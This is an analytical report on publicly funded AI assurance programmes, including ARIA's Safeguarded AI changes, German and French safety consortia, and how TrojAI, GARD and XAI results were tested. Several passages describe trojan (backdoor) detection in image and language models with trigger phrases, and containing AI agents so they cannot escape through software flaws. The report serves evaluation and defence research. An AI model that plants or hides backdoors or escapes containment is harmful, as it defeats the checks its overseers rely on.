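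All of these successes concern software, and finding proofs was only one of the award's four objectives. The team would also have taught AI to build world models, reason consistently from them, and train controllers that could be proved safe. An AI that can prove a property of a compression library may still be unable to model a hospital's supply chain accurately. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She suggested having an AI learn a certificate instead, such as the danger score described above.

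ARIA had also foreseen part of the problem, though it misjudged how fast AI would improve. Dalrymple's plan relied on leading companies' models from the start, and the 2025 call asked applicants to predict how much general improvements in AI would contribute to their results.

I think cancelling the award was reasonable. The new organisation would have spent part of its two years recruiting staff and setting up security, while companies improved the models anyway. But Dalrymple may also have expected nobody to win because the conditions were strict or strong teams were scarce. ARIA stopped the selection before finding out how good the proposals were.

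### The other two reasons

ARIA gave a different reason for dropping the physical applications. It said AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The 2024 plan was to keep a dual-use system, which can do serious harm as well as good, in a secure facility and release only narrow products with guarantees. If anyone can use an equally powerful model directly, releasing only these products no longer keeps dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them.

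ARIA does not name a model that falsified the hypothesis, or explain whether "openly available" means a model that anyone can download or a commercial service, which its owner can monitor or switch off. Its later cybersecurity call cites examples that show what models can do, but not who can use those capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and its Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

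ARIA's argument is about misuse. Even if it is correct, it supports spending more on defence against attacks but does not show that the physical demonstrations had lost their value. A grid operator that wants to automate its network needs to know that the controller is safe, however many dangerous models exist elsewhere. Ammann still lists grid balancing and clinical trials among the uses she hopes for.

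The third reason concerns the prospects for international agreement. Dalrymple had used a simple game-theory model to work out when rival countries and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. In his model, it mattered that this route took less than 15 years and produced more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. In the second thesis, Ammann writes that a timely consensus has become less likely, and that the programme will instead focus on making society more resilient.

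She gives no evidence for this judgement, though it follows from the first reason. If powerful AI arrives sooner, there is less time to build a demonstration and then persuade governments. But the demonstrations were supposed to produce the consensus, so cancelling them makes consensus even less likely.

### Which changes were to the goal?

The two cancellations differ in kind. Without the £18 million award, ARIA could still have pursued its original goal by using other organisations' models to write world models and proofs. Dropping the physical deployments changed the goal itself:

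| | First thesis, 2024 | Second thesis, 2026 | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the AI | Leading models adapted by a new non-profit | Leading models as companies release them | Method |
| Tools | Mainly for control of physical systems | Also for software, hardware and scientific models | Scope |
| First demonstration | AI that runs or advises a physical system with a guarantee | AI that helps to prove software secure | Goal |
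| Wider aim | Agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | A society that is harder to attack | Goal |

ARIA says the core mission, "building a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI", is unchanged, but in 2024 the toolkit was meant for building gatekeepers. The first demonstrations will now mostly produce evidence about software that AI helped to write or verify, which makes the programme more like the AI Cyber Challenge than before. The project on containing AI agents is closest to the original idea. If a team proves that the software around an agent has no exploitable flaw, the agent cannot escape through one, but it could still misuse the access it has been given.

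ARIA has also given up some control over the results. Dalrymple originally wanted the machine-learning team to work in secret because its methods would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" if they got out. By November 2025, he hoped leading AI companies would use the programme's open-source tools to train their next models in formal reasoning. The tools were always going to be public, but the companies that build on them will decide who gets the resulting capabilities, and they do not have to follow the governance rules ARIA wrote for the non-profit.

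### The helicopter precedent

ARIA's new goal relies on the example of HACMS, Kathleen Fisher's former DARPA programme. HACMS ran from 2012 to 2017 and protected a helicopter from professional attackers. One verified component was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs separate).

HACMS is a better precedent for the new goal than for the old one. Programmers wrote seL4 by hand, so its success shows that proofs can make conventional software very hard to attack. It provides little evidence about whether anyone can prove that a neural network will run a grid safely.

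Few companies have followed the example, mainly because verification takes so much work. Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, verifying the 4.9 million lines of Wireshark, one of the programs in the AI Cyber Challenge, would take more than 14,000 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of this work, since a small checker can catch any mistakes in the proofs.

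A proof would not stop every attack. ARIA's call excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers' products or use physical signals such as a chip's power consumption. ARIA estimates that the attacks the call covers account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Most of the cost would therefore remain even if every program had a perfect proof, although defenders could then concentrate on the remaining threats.

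### What have the funded teams produced?

The public results so far are mostly preparation. ARIA gives the most detail about SAILS, a team working on supply chains for medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for AI with guarantees. It is now working with companies to build and test such systems. ARIA wanted this from the first phase, but the second phase was meant to pay for full products.

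ARIA wants the 22 theory projects to work together on a single document, about as long as a dissertation, that defines the languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Under the 2025 schedule, the software teams were to receive it in September 2026, but ARIA does not appear to have announced a finished version.

Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, theorists who lead two of the projects, wrote a 2026 paper on combining Lyapunov functions, which Ammann lists as further reading. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles down, and finding one proves that the system is stable. If engineers can combine the functions for separate parts of a grid, they may not need to find one for the whole grid at once. That would help with the physical systems that ARIA has postponed.

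### What would count as success in 2027?

In the narrow sense, Ammann defines success as "credible proof points" before the programme ends. These would be applications that demonstrate AI-assisted proofs on important systems, and a toolkit that makes the demonstrations possible. She hopes for three kinds of impact:

- **Direct:** teams produce verified software and other systems that users can compare with what they have now.
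- **Ecosystem:** researchers and companies keep building on the open-source tools after the funding ends.
- **Discursive:** the results change what AI developers, engineers and regulators believe is possible.

This is harder to fail than the 2024 plan. Dalrymple wanted a system that beat existing operations in both performance and robustness, which an outsider could have checked. Ammann's thesis sets no minimum size for a verified system and no limit on its cost. ARIA also plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious, and the cybersecurity teams choose a new target every eight weeks. Frequent revision makes sense when AI is improving so quickly, but teams could choose whatever they already know they can prove.

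ARIA could still bring physical systems back into the programme. Ammann leaves open whether it will invite more applications in 2027, but a team that started then would have at most a year to deploy anything.

The cybersecurity call sets a more demanding test, describing adoption by the people who run critical systems as the programme's "ultimate test of success". Outsiders will be able to check for adoption, but perhaps not by the end of 2027, because the teams may still be finishing their software a month before the programme closes.

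## What did the German and French government-funded consortia on AI assurance deliver?

Germany's KI-Absicherung delivered a worked example of how to argue that a pedestrian detector is safe, but its members did not claim to have proved any detector safe. France's Confiance.ai delivered an engineering method and a catalogue of tools, which its industrial partners tried on their own problems. Both consortia reported success, but no outside body appears to have published a test of their claims.

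### Who took part and what they promised

KI-Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI") ran from July 2019 to June 2022. Volkswagen led it, and the 24 partners also included three other carmakers, five suppliers and eight research institutes. Fraunhofer IAIS, which coordinated the science, gives the budget as €41 million on its page *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. Germany's economics ministry paid €19.2 million of that, or 47%.

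The partners wanted to work out how a company could show that AI for automated driving is safe, using pedestrian detection as their example. KI Absicherung (2021) described the aim in English as making safety "verifiable", while Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, used "provable". Both words referred to safety supported by a chain of evidence that safety experts would accept, not to formal verification. The partners hoped the whole industry would agree on how to build such a chain.

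Confiance.ai ran from 2021 to September 2024. The French news site ActuIA puts its budget at €45 million over four years. The research institute IRT SystemX led 13 founding members, including Airbus, Renault, Thales and the supplier Valeo, which also took part in the German project. According to ActuIA, the founding members promised an open and "sovereign" platform of software tools for putting AI safely into critical products. Nearly fifty organisations eventually joined.

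### From a missed pedestrian to a measurable requirement

The German method starts from two ends. Safety engineers work down from an accident to its possible causes, and AI developers work up from the known weaknesses of neural networks. Nagel (2022), in *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung*, Valeo's final report on its part of the project, describes how the two meet:

1. Describe where the car will drive, including the junctions, weather, light and road users it may meet.
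2. Name the action that causes the accident. Here, the car fails to brake although a pedestrian is within the zone that is dangerous at its current speed.
3. List the ways this could happen, and link each one to a weakness of the network.
4. Write a requirement that rules out each failure, with a metric to check it.
5. Find a measure that reduces the weakness, test it, and record the result as evidence.
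6. Join the pieces into an assurance case, drawn as a graph.

To get the two groups to work together, the partners paired the developers of each promising method with a "safety buddy", who worked out what the method could contribute to the argument. They first held workshops on single methods, then found it more useful to discuss several methods that address the same weakness together.

One of these weaknesses was brittleness, where a network does well on clear pictures but fails on slightly disturbed ones. The partners used software to add three disturbances (bright sunlight, random noise and motion blur) to ordinary test pictures, then compared the network's performance on the altered and original pictures. If a detector found 95 of 100 pedestrians in the clear pictures and 76 in the blurred ones, it would have kept 80% of its performance and would fail a requirement to keep 90%.

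The main countermeasure was AugMix, a way of training the network on mixtures of altered pictures. The safety argument had to show that AugMix made the network more robust and that any side effects were negligible. Valeo compared an ordinary network with one trained with AugMix, but Nagel's account does not include the scores.

Valeo then tried to calculate how much confidence such tests justify. It used Dempster–Shafer theory, which gives a range instead of a single probability. To take invented numbers, an expert might assign 0.8 to the claim that the network withstands noise, 0.1 to the claim that it does not, and leave 0.1 undecided. The range is then 0.8 to 0.9. For blur, with 0.6 for, 0.1 against and 0.3 undecided, it is 0.6 to 0.9. If the main claim requires both and the two judgements are independent, then

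lowest confidence = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

highest confidence = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

A full safety argument has many more branches, so the lower figure can become very small even if each piece of evidence looks good. The calculation is useful for showing this, but its inputs are experts' opinions.

Besides detecting a pedestrian, an emergency braking system has to estimate how far away the pedestrian is, predict where they will walk, and work out whether their path will cross the car's. According to Nagel, the project's test results mainly concerned detecting pedestrians in 2D images. To estimate what the results meant for the whole braking system, Valeo had to assume fictitious algorithms for the missing parts.

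### A monitor that failed its check

The draft safety argument also relied on a monitor that would detect unfamiliar conditions. Bosch had built a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on one kind of scene should reconstruct other kinds badly, so a large reconstruction error could set off an alarm.

Valeo checked this in 2020. The project's own pictures had too little variety in weather and light, so Valeo used Synthia, another set of synthetic street scenes. It trained the autoencoder on dawn scenes, then tested it on new dawn scenes and scenes of rain, autumn and winter nights. The autoencoder's errors on familiar and unfamiliar scenes overlapped too much to distinguish the two, and five other measures did no better.

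Valeo also trained a second network on the dawn scenes to label every pixel. Its labels were unusable in the unfamiliar examples, where a driver would need the alarm. The engineers looked at about 50 more images and found no link between the autoencoder's errors and wrong labels. Nagel concludes that Valeo could not confirm that the monitor worked for its intended purpose.

This is one of the most useful results in the public record, because one partner tested another partner's work and reported that it failed. The partners also excluded the argument for a method called Meta LRP from the overall safety case because they had no experimental evidence for it.

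However, testing every method this way took a lot of effort, and by mid-2021 Valeo was building shared benchmarks instead. Nagel points out that benchmarks usually report only one training run for each network, so an apparent improvement may be luck.

### What the German partners reported at the end

The partners presented their results in Berlin on 23 June 2022. Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the project had "created an industry consensus" on how to build a safety argument from evidence. Volkswagen had originally worded the goal more modestly, saying that the findings should support such a consensus, as quoted in the final report by the engineering company umlaut. *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, 2022), published two weeks after the event, still described the consensus as something "to be achieved", though the text may have been written earlier. Agreement among the partners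 would be valuable because they include much of the German car industry, but it would not bind anyone else.

The numbers in the public record mostly measure work done. The project planned 147 results, including 81 documents, 31 pieces of software and 11 neural networks. Nagel reports that Valeo met all six milestones on time. The fifth, for example, required the partners to specify, implement, evaluate and document every method, so they could meet it even if a method performed badly.

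Another partner, the German Aerospace Center (DLR), was more explicit about the limits. In its final report, *KI Absicherung*, Gimm and Schicktanz (2022) write that the team responsible for the safety argument did not claim it could produce a complete safety proof for an actual pedestrian detector. The project therefore showed what such a proof might look like and filled in some of it, but a carmaker would still have to supply the rest for its own vehicle.

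### The French method

Confiance.ai covered the whole engineering process, from the first requirements to monitoring a system in use. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) sorts the tools into nine groups. Some help engineers manage data and models, evaluate and deploy components, and operate the finished system. Others measure robustness, explainability and uncertainty. One tool, AIMOS from the public research institute CEA-List, automates reliability tests. Like the Germans, the French partners used assurance cases, according to IRT Saint Exupéry, a founding member.

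Thales applied the method to software that finds objects in aerial photographs. Its engineers checked that the algorithm was correct, added synthetic pictures to improve the training data, and evaluated and monitored the system using scores for different aspects of trustworthiness. IRT SystemX describes these as "initial steps" towards using a learned component in a critical system.

Renault already knew that AI could check the welds on vehicle frames, but its quality managers were reluctant to use the system, especially for critical welds. The partners evaluated the system's robustness, explanations and monitoring, in what IRT SystemX calls the first end-to-end evaluation of the method. It was a good trial because the managers had to decide whether to use the system. IRT SystemX does not report what they decided.

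The only performance figure in the announcement comes from Air Liquide, which uses cameras to count gas bottles. Rain, snow and darkness caused errors. The company used generative AI to remove raindrops and snowflakes from the pictures and make night scenes look like daytime, so that the counting model could work without retraining. IRT SystemX reports precision above 98%.

In the technical sense, precision is the share of detected bottles that are real, so missed bottles don't affect it. If a yard holds 100 bottles and the system reports 80, of which 79 are real, its precision is 98.75% but the stock record is 20 bottles short. IRT SystemX gives no figure for missed bottles or for precision before the change. Generative AI can also add or remove objects when it alters a picture, so a convincing test would compare the system's counts with counts by hand.

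By the end of the programme, the partners had written more than 130 guidelines, built 50 engineering tools and tried them on over a dozen industrial cases. Juliette Mattioli of Thales, who chaired the steering committee, called the results "remarkable in many respects". The partners chose the cases, ran the trials in their own engineering systems and announced the results.

### Standards, products and successors

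The evidence that both consortia took part in standards work is stronger than the evidence that they changed a standard. Fraunhofer IAIS planned to bring the German results to ASAM, an automotive standards body, and to the committee for ISO/PAS 8800, a document on safe AI in road vehicles. According to Nagel, Valeo and other partners helped to draft ISO/PAS 8800. The drafting gave them a way to pass on what they had learned, but their involvement does not show how much of their method the committee adopted.

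Standardisation was a separate part of the French government initiative that included Confiance.ai, according to IRT SystemX's *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024). IRT SystemX (2025) nevertheless claims a key role in developing European standards for evaluating and certifying AI components. Confiance.ai also signed an agreement in 2022 with VDE, a German technology organisation, to create a joint certification label. In March 2024, IRT SystemX still referred to it as a future label.

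In December 2022, Valeo listed five planned product uses for its results from 2025 onwards, including pedestrian detection in its parking system and better perception in two driving systems. It planned to hand the relevant work to its development engineers in 2023 and to a factory in 2024. These plans are not evidence that the results reached any car.

The French results led mainly to services for other companies. ActuIA reports that Airbus Protect offers tools for complying with regulations, Sopra Steria helps companies put AI into production, and the engineering school CentraleSupélec teaches a specialised master's degree with IRT SystemX. The partners also planned a start-up to sell software for managing AI components. The new European Trustworthy AI Association now maintains the method and tools, according to IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI*.

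German industry followed KI-Absicherung with another publicly funded project. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes work on the same task, pedestrian detection, in three use cases of increasing complexity. The project was due to present its findings at the IAA Transportation trade fair in 2026, four years after KI-Absicherung ended. A second project on the same task suggests that the first left important questions open.

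### What a consortium changes

In a consortium, unlike a DARPA programme, the companies that have the problem help to define it and are the first to use the results. A research agency, for example, would probably not have known about Renault's reluctant quality managers, and a team working only on public datasets would not have had to convince them.

The partners also put in money. The ministry covered less than half of KI-Absicherung's budget, and Valeo paid for extra hours that the grant did not cover. Companies that pay have a reason to work on what they need, but also commercial reasons to keep some results private. For instance, Valeo's estimate of the work's market value is in a non-public report to the funder.

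Working together also caused problems. Two companies produced the synthetic images for KI-Absicherung. The partners had agreed on a common label format in November 2019, but neither company's images fully followed it. Developers had to write scripts to correct the data, then more scripts to fix errors in those corrections. Some errors could not be fixed, so some networks could use only part of the data.

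The biggest difference is what happens when an approach disappoints. In the first half of 2021, the German partners decided that their three lines of argument for the safety case were not promising enough. They stopped one early, moved its staff to other tasks and reorganised the rest around individual weaknesses such as brittleness. This was a sensible correction, but Nagel describes no review at which the ministry would drop a partner, and no rival team was working on the same question with a different method.

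Each partner also reported on its own share of the work. Valeo's final report is 169 pages long, and the University of Wuppertal's, *KI-Absicherung partnerspezifischer Abschlussbericht* (Gottschalk, Bracke and colleagues, 2022), is 38. This matters because the failure of Bosch's monitor, for example, is described in Valeo's report, more than 140 pages in.

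## Who tests the results, and what do independent testers find?

Of the American research programmes, TrojAI had the most independent testing. Its teams never saw the models used to score their detectors, and a public website listed every result. The testers found that some detectors did very well on the models they were trained on but badly on hidden ones, and that early detectors rarely worked well on the next round's models. XAI's teams ran many of their own experiments. GARD's plan put a government evaluator in charge of testing, but DARPA does not appear to have published the scores.

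### Who controlled each step

The entries for GARD and Safeguarded AI describe plans.

| Programme | Who chose the tests | Who ran them | What teams knew beforehand | Who published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | Teams, later with the Naval Research Laboratory | Mostly the teams in phase 1 | Their own test problems | Teams and DARPA |
| GARD | Government evaluator, with suggestions from teams | Government evaluator | The scenarios | DARPA, without scores |
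| Assured Autonomy | Teams that supplied the vehicles | Those teams and the tool developers | The vehicles and tasks | Teams, and DARPA with few figures |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Organisers | Organisers | The type of task, but not the planted flaws | DARPA and the organisers |
| TrojAI | Test-and-evaluation team | NIST | Labelled examples, but not the hidden models | NIST, then testers and teams jointly |
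| Safeguarded AI (2026 call) | Building teams choose what to verify | A separate team of attackers | – | – |

The Naval Research Laboratory was XAI's official evaluator, but in the first phase it mainly gave the research teams a template for their evaluations. According to Gunning and Aha, each team then picked a test problem, trained its system, ran the experiment with users and measured how well the explanations worked. A team could therefore choose a problem that suited its method.

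The laboratory wrote the template with help from IHMC, the team that DARPA was paying to study the psychology of explanation, and IHMC's model determined what to measure. IHMC was probably well placed to advise, but DARPA had also left it to validate its own model, so the plan included no independent check of that model.

GARD's plan separated the roles more. The government evaluator would design the scenarios and run the tests. A separate team in TA2, the area DARPA closed to anyone building defences, would supply the testbed, the attacks and older defences as baselines.

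This separation protects the scores, because GARD's DIBD ratio compares a new defence with a baseline, and a badly built baseline makes the new defence look better. For example, a classifier under attack might be right 10% of the time with no defence, 30% with the baseline and 40% with the new defence. The DIBD is then 1.5, below the second-phase target of 2. If a carelessly built baseline reaches only 20%, the DIBD doubles to 3 and the new defence meets the target. DARPA warned of a similar problem with one of its secondary measures, which "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense".

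GARD's defence teams could suggest test scenarios and were to have "ample notice" of them. Some notice was reasonable, because a team cannot protect a camera system against printed stickers without preparing for that task. But the notice also let teams prepare for particular tests, although DARPA wanted defences that work in general.

### TrojAI's sealed server

TrojAI's testers came from NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. Together they produced 19,264 models for 27 rounds. Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020), in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, describe the basic arrangement, which NIST ran as follows:

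1. A team packs its detector into a container, a single file that holds the program and all the software it needs, and shares the file with NIST through Google Drive.
2. NIST's system checks for new files about every ten minutes. It copies each container to a virtual machine with no connection to the internet or to other teams' software.
3. The detector examines the hidden models and gives each one a probability of containing a trojan.
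4. NIST's system calculates the scores, updates the public leaderboard and sends the detailed logs only to the team concerned.

According to Reese and colleagues, NIST chose not to send the hidden models to the teams and ask for their answers. People could have inspected the models and solved some cases by hand, but IARPA wanted automatic detection. The teams might also have learned how the testers had designed the trojans.

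The sealed server made more work for the teams. Researchers often have to restart their software or correct a setting, but they couldn't do that on NIST's machines. A team whose program crashed had to repair it, upload it again and wait. NIST therefore set up extra machines with a few public models, where teams could check that their software ran. To get an official score, the software also had to be able to retrain itself on new models, so that other people could use it after the round.

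According to NIST's guide, the leaderboard shows each team's best result with a 95% confidence interval. A separate table lists all the submissions, so outsiders can see the failures as well as the successes. But the best score from 40 submissions is partly due to luck, so the testers needed a way to check whether a high score was real.

### Known models and hidden models

In most rounds, the testers divided the models into three sets. Teams received the training set with labels. The test set stayed on the server and produced the leaderboard scores. The testers also kept back a holdout set, which did not count towards the leaderboard.

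A detector that does much better on the training set than on the hidden sets has memorised the training examples. If it does much better on the test set than on the holdout set, the team has probably tuned it to the leaderboard. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could keep whichever changes raised their score without understanding why those changes worked.

The testers looked for both problems in the image-classification round of February 2021, which had 1,007 labelled models and 288 in each hidden set. One group, from Purdue, Rutgers and the contractor Perspecta, made a poor first submission. Its next three did very well on the training set but poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth did worse than those three on the training set but better on the hidden sets, and beat IARPA's target.

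These scores are cross-entropy, where lower is better, and IARPA's target was 0.347. Reese and colleagues show the scores only in a graph, so the numbers in this example are invented. Detector A is always 95% confident in its answer. It is right about every training model but only 75% of the hidden ones. Detector B is always 85% confident and is right about 90% of the models in both sets.

| | Training models | Hidden models |
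|---|---|---|
| Detector A | −ln 0.95 = 0.05 | 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 3.00 = 0.79 |
| Detector B | 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 1.90 = 0.34 | 0.34 |

If the team could test only on models it already had, it would choose A and report a score nearly seven times better than the target. On new models, A does worse than guessing, which scores 0.693, while B just meets the target. The team could reach the wrong conclusion without being dishonest.

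The testers found no sign of tuning to the leaderboard, since scores on the test set were not significantly better than on the holdout set. However, the published graphs cover only three groups' submissions in one early round.

The check also became impossible in the three later language-model rounds, which had no holdout set. The April 2024 round had only 12 hidden models. If half of those contained trojans, a detector that ranked the models at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect score. Sixty such attempts, about a month's worth at two a day, would have a 6% chance of producing at least one perfect score. The detectors that scored perfectly in that round did not rank models at random, but a small test that people can take repeatedly is much easier to pass by luck.

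### From one round to the next

The testers then ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. The Purdue group's August 2020 detectors did well on their own round, but only somewhat well on the December models and badly on those from the following February. Detectors from the University of California, San Diego, did well on the December models but badly on those from the other two rounds. SRI's December detector did slightly worse on its own round and slightly better on the others.

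By February 2021, some of the Purdue group's new detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. The final report describes this as a success for the programme. I think it is weaker evidence than it appears, because teams could have trained their detectors on the labelled models from older rounds, which were already available. Running an old detector on newer models is a stricter test, and none of the detectors did well on it.

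These comparisons required access to every team's software, which APL also used to combine the best detector from each team. In the February 2021 round, the combination reduced cross-entropy to 0.228, from 0.322 for the best single detector. It beat the best single detector in 10 of the 11 rounds that APL examined.

A tester shared by all teams can also enter a simple program for comparison. A leaderboard snapshot from the October 2024 round on removing trojans from language models lists an entry called "trojai-example", which is also the name of the template software that NIST gave to teams. It came third of seven, ahead of four research entries that would otherwise have looked more useful than they were.

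### How much depends on the settings?

A detector has settings that control how it learns, and its developers choose the values that work best. To find out what would happen if somebody else chose different values, the testers took two leading detectors, one from ICSI and one from the Purdue group, and tried 128 values of each setting within the range the developers recommended. They changed one setting at a time, and for each value they retrained the detector and ran it on 119 models, which gave 15,232 answers per setting.

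Both detectors use gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each one correcting the errors of those before it.

| Detector | Setting | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI | Number of features that trees may use | 3,135 | 20.6% |
| ICSI | Learning rate (how much each tree corrects) | 1,559 | 10.2% |
| ICSI | Number of trees | 920 | 6.0% |
| ICSI | Maximum depth of a tree | 818 | 5.4% |
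| ICSI | Minimum examples needed to split a branch | 212 | 1.4% |
| ICSI | Minimum examples at the end of a branch | 158 | 1.0% |
| Purdue group | Learning rate | 1,382 | 9.1% |
| Purdue group | Maximum depth of a tree | 1,139 | 7.5% |
| Purdue group | Number of trees | 1,077 | 7.1% |
| Purdue group | Amount of noise added | 1,024 | 6.7% |
| Purdue group | Number of samples | 1,024 | 6.7% |

With well-chosen settings, ICSI's detector made very few mistakes. Changing the number of features raised its error rate to about one in five, even though every value was in the recommended range. The Purdue group's detector made more mistakes at its best but was less sensitive to its settings. The figure of 1,024 is exactly eight models times 128 values, so the last two settings probably had no effect, and the detector got the same eight models wrong each time.

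A leaderboard score does not show this difference, which matters to anyone retraining a detector for a new kind of model, who would need labelled models to find good settings and might not have enough of them. The study covers only two detectors and one set of models, which the final report seems to have mislabelled. The report lists the set as the object-detection round of August 2022, but its scores for both detectors match those for the PDF malware round.

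### Tuning to the score

Testing on hidden data cannot stop a team from improving its score in a way that does little for users. In one round, a team made 14 more submissions after its 30th and cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26, moving from close to IARPA's target to comfortably meeting it. Its AUC, which measures ranking, rose only from 0.959 to 0.966, so the gain came mostly from more accurate confidence estimates rather than from better detection of trojans.

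In the PDF round, another submission gave only two answers, 0 and 0.92. It had a cross-entropy of 0.147 and an AUC of 0.958. If half of the 120 hidden models contained trojans, these scores fit a detector that caught all 60 and wrongly flagged five clean models:

(60 × 0.083 + 5 × 2.526) / 120 = 0.147

The same team also submitted a version with a full range of probabilities. Its AUC was better, at 0.992, but its cross-entropy, IARPA's original measure, was worse, at 0.244. An analyst with time to examine only ten suspicious models would prefer this version, because the other one gives the same probability to all 65 models it flags.

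APL noticed these patterns because it tracked several measures and could see every submission. The programme later switched to AUC, which removed the reward for this kind of tuning. A team reporting its own results could have chosen whichever measure looked better.

### What independent testing costs

Testing takes substantial resources, and much of TrojAI's work went into making models to test. The team used 19,264 models in its test rounds and trained at least 28,235 more that were surplus or not accurate enough, so nearly 60% of the models it made were never used in a round.

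This expense limits what testers can examine, especially with large language models. Independent testing was therefore weakest for the systems that most worried the programme's own researchers.

Tests also go out of date. GARD's plan allowed the government to revise the list of attacks and required the testbed team to add new ones as researchers published them. TrojAI introduced new kinds of model and trojan. This kept the tests relevant but made progress hard to measure, since a higher score in a later round may only mean that the round was easier. The testers could still fall behind. The April 2024 round used only fixed trigger phrases, although one of the testers, Keltin Grimes, has helped to build trojans that respond to a whole subject.

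An open leaderboard does not guarantee that outsiders will take part either. Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped to involve the wider research community more than they did, although researchers around the world used the published models.

### Should teams test their own work?

There is a good case for letting research teams test their own systems. A team knows how its system works and can investigate a failure, whereas a sealed server returns little more than a score and some logs. Oregon State's researchers redesigned their XAI system after watching people struggle with it, and they would not have known to do so from a ranking. Explanations for a drone operator and an intelligence analyst also need different tests, so a common test could be unfair to both. Experiments with people are slow and expensive to repeat.

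These are reasons for teams to experiment while they develop a system, but not to rely on those experiments as final evidence. A team that picks its own problem, measure and stopping point has many chances to get a good result by accident. TrojAI's teams had both kinds of test, since they could experiment freely on labelled models before submitting to the server. The hidden scores may have helped development too, because the Purdue group improved its detector after three submissions that looked excellent on the models it already had.

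XAI could have done something similar at moderate cost. Each team could have designed its own study, and the Naval Research Laboratory could then have repeated the most important comparison with new participants and a measure chosen in advance.

### ARIA's attackers

ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call has two tracks. Teams in Track 1 build software and prove that it is secure, and Track 2 is for "adversarial evaluation", in which a separate team attacks the software. Hidden data matter less here than in TrojAI, because anyone with the proof and the checking program can repeat the check. The attackers look for what the proof left out, such as a wrong assumption about the hardware or a missing requirement. The professional attackers who failed to take over the HACMS helicopter had a similar role.

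This is stronger than letting the builders judge their own specifications, but the builders will still choose what to verify. An attack can fail because the software is secure, because the target was easy to defend, or because the attackers ran out of time. To know which, outsiders would need to know how long the attackers worked, what access they had and which attacks they tried, including those that failed.

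## What did the arrival of foundation models do to these programmes?

Foundation models overtook some of these programmes' methods, but agencies are still paying for research on most of the same problems. DARPA's older programmes finished as planned. IARPA added language models to TrojAI, DARPA built its AI Cyber Challenge around them, and ARIA cancelled the part of Safeguarded AI that it expected them to make unnecessary. By early 2026, a general-purpose coding agent could repair about 45 of the 63 flaws planted in the AI Cyber Challenge. The seven finalists had together repaired 43, though unlike the agent, they had to find the flaws first.

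### The programmes and the models of their time

This table lists each programme beside a leading AI system of the time. AlphaGo was DeepMind's Go-playing program, BERT was a Google language model, and the transformer is the neural-network design used in today's language models.

| Programme | Call or launch | Leading AI then | What the planners had in mind | End or main change | Leading AI by then |
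|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | 2016 | AlphaGo | Classifiers for analysts, agents that control drones | 2021 | GPT-3 |
| Assured Autonomy | Aug 2017 | First transformer | A few learned components in a vehicle | May 2022 (plan) | GPT-3 |
| GARD | Feb 2019 | BERT, GPT-2 | Classifiers of images, sound and video | Fiscal 2024 | GPT-4 |
| TrojAI | May 2019 | BERT, GPT-2 | Image classifiers at first | About the end of 2024 | o1 |
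| KI-Absicherung | July 2019 | BERT, GPT-2 | Pedestrian detectors | June 2022 | GPT-3 |
| Confiance.ai | 2021 | GPT-3 | Learned components in industrial products | Sept 2024 | GPT-4 |
| AI Cyber Challenge | 2023 | GPT-4 | Large language models | Aug 2025 | GPT-5 |
| Safeguarded AI | Feb 2024 | GPT-4 | Leading models as assistants, controllers that software can verify | Changed Nov 2025, due to end 2027 | Gemini 3 Pro |

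TrojAI's end date is an estimate. Reese and colleagues list DeepSeek's R1, a model from January 2025, among the developments since the programme ended.

The calls from 2016 to 2019 were written mostly for narrow models, which did one job, such as labelling pictures, and chose from a fixed list of answers. Testers could count the wrong labels, and researchers could usually obtain the model and look inside it. A large language model does many jobs and answers in free text, and its developer may keep the weights secret. Researchers therefore needed a new definition of failure as well as new tools.

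### How quickly does a research plan go out of date?

When ARIA explained its change of plan in November 2025, it showed a graph with data from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's success to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

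chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a 15-minute task and a 20% chance at a four-hour one.

About 640 days passed between ARIA publishing its plan in early 2024 and the change in November 2025. METR has estimated that the time horizon has doubled about every 207 days since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published after ARIA's decision, gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

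| Doubling time | Doublings in 640 days | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 640 / 207 = 3.1 | About 8.5 times |
| 89 days | 640 / 89 = 7.2 | About 146 times |

A horizon of 10 minutes would have grown to about 85 minutes at the slower rate and about 24 hours at the faster one. The 89-day figure fits ARIA's period better, but a few unusual models can more easily distort a trend over a shorter period. Either rate would have made it risky to spend two years training a specialised model.

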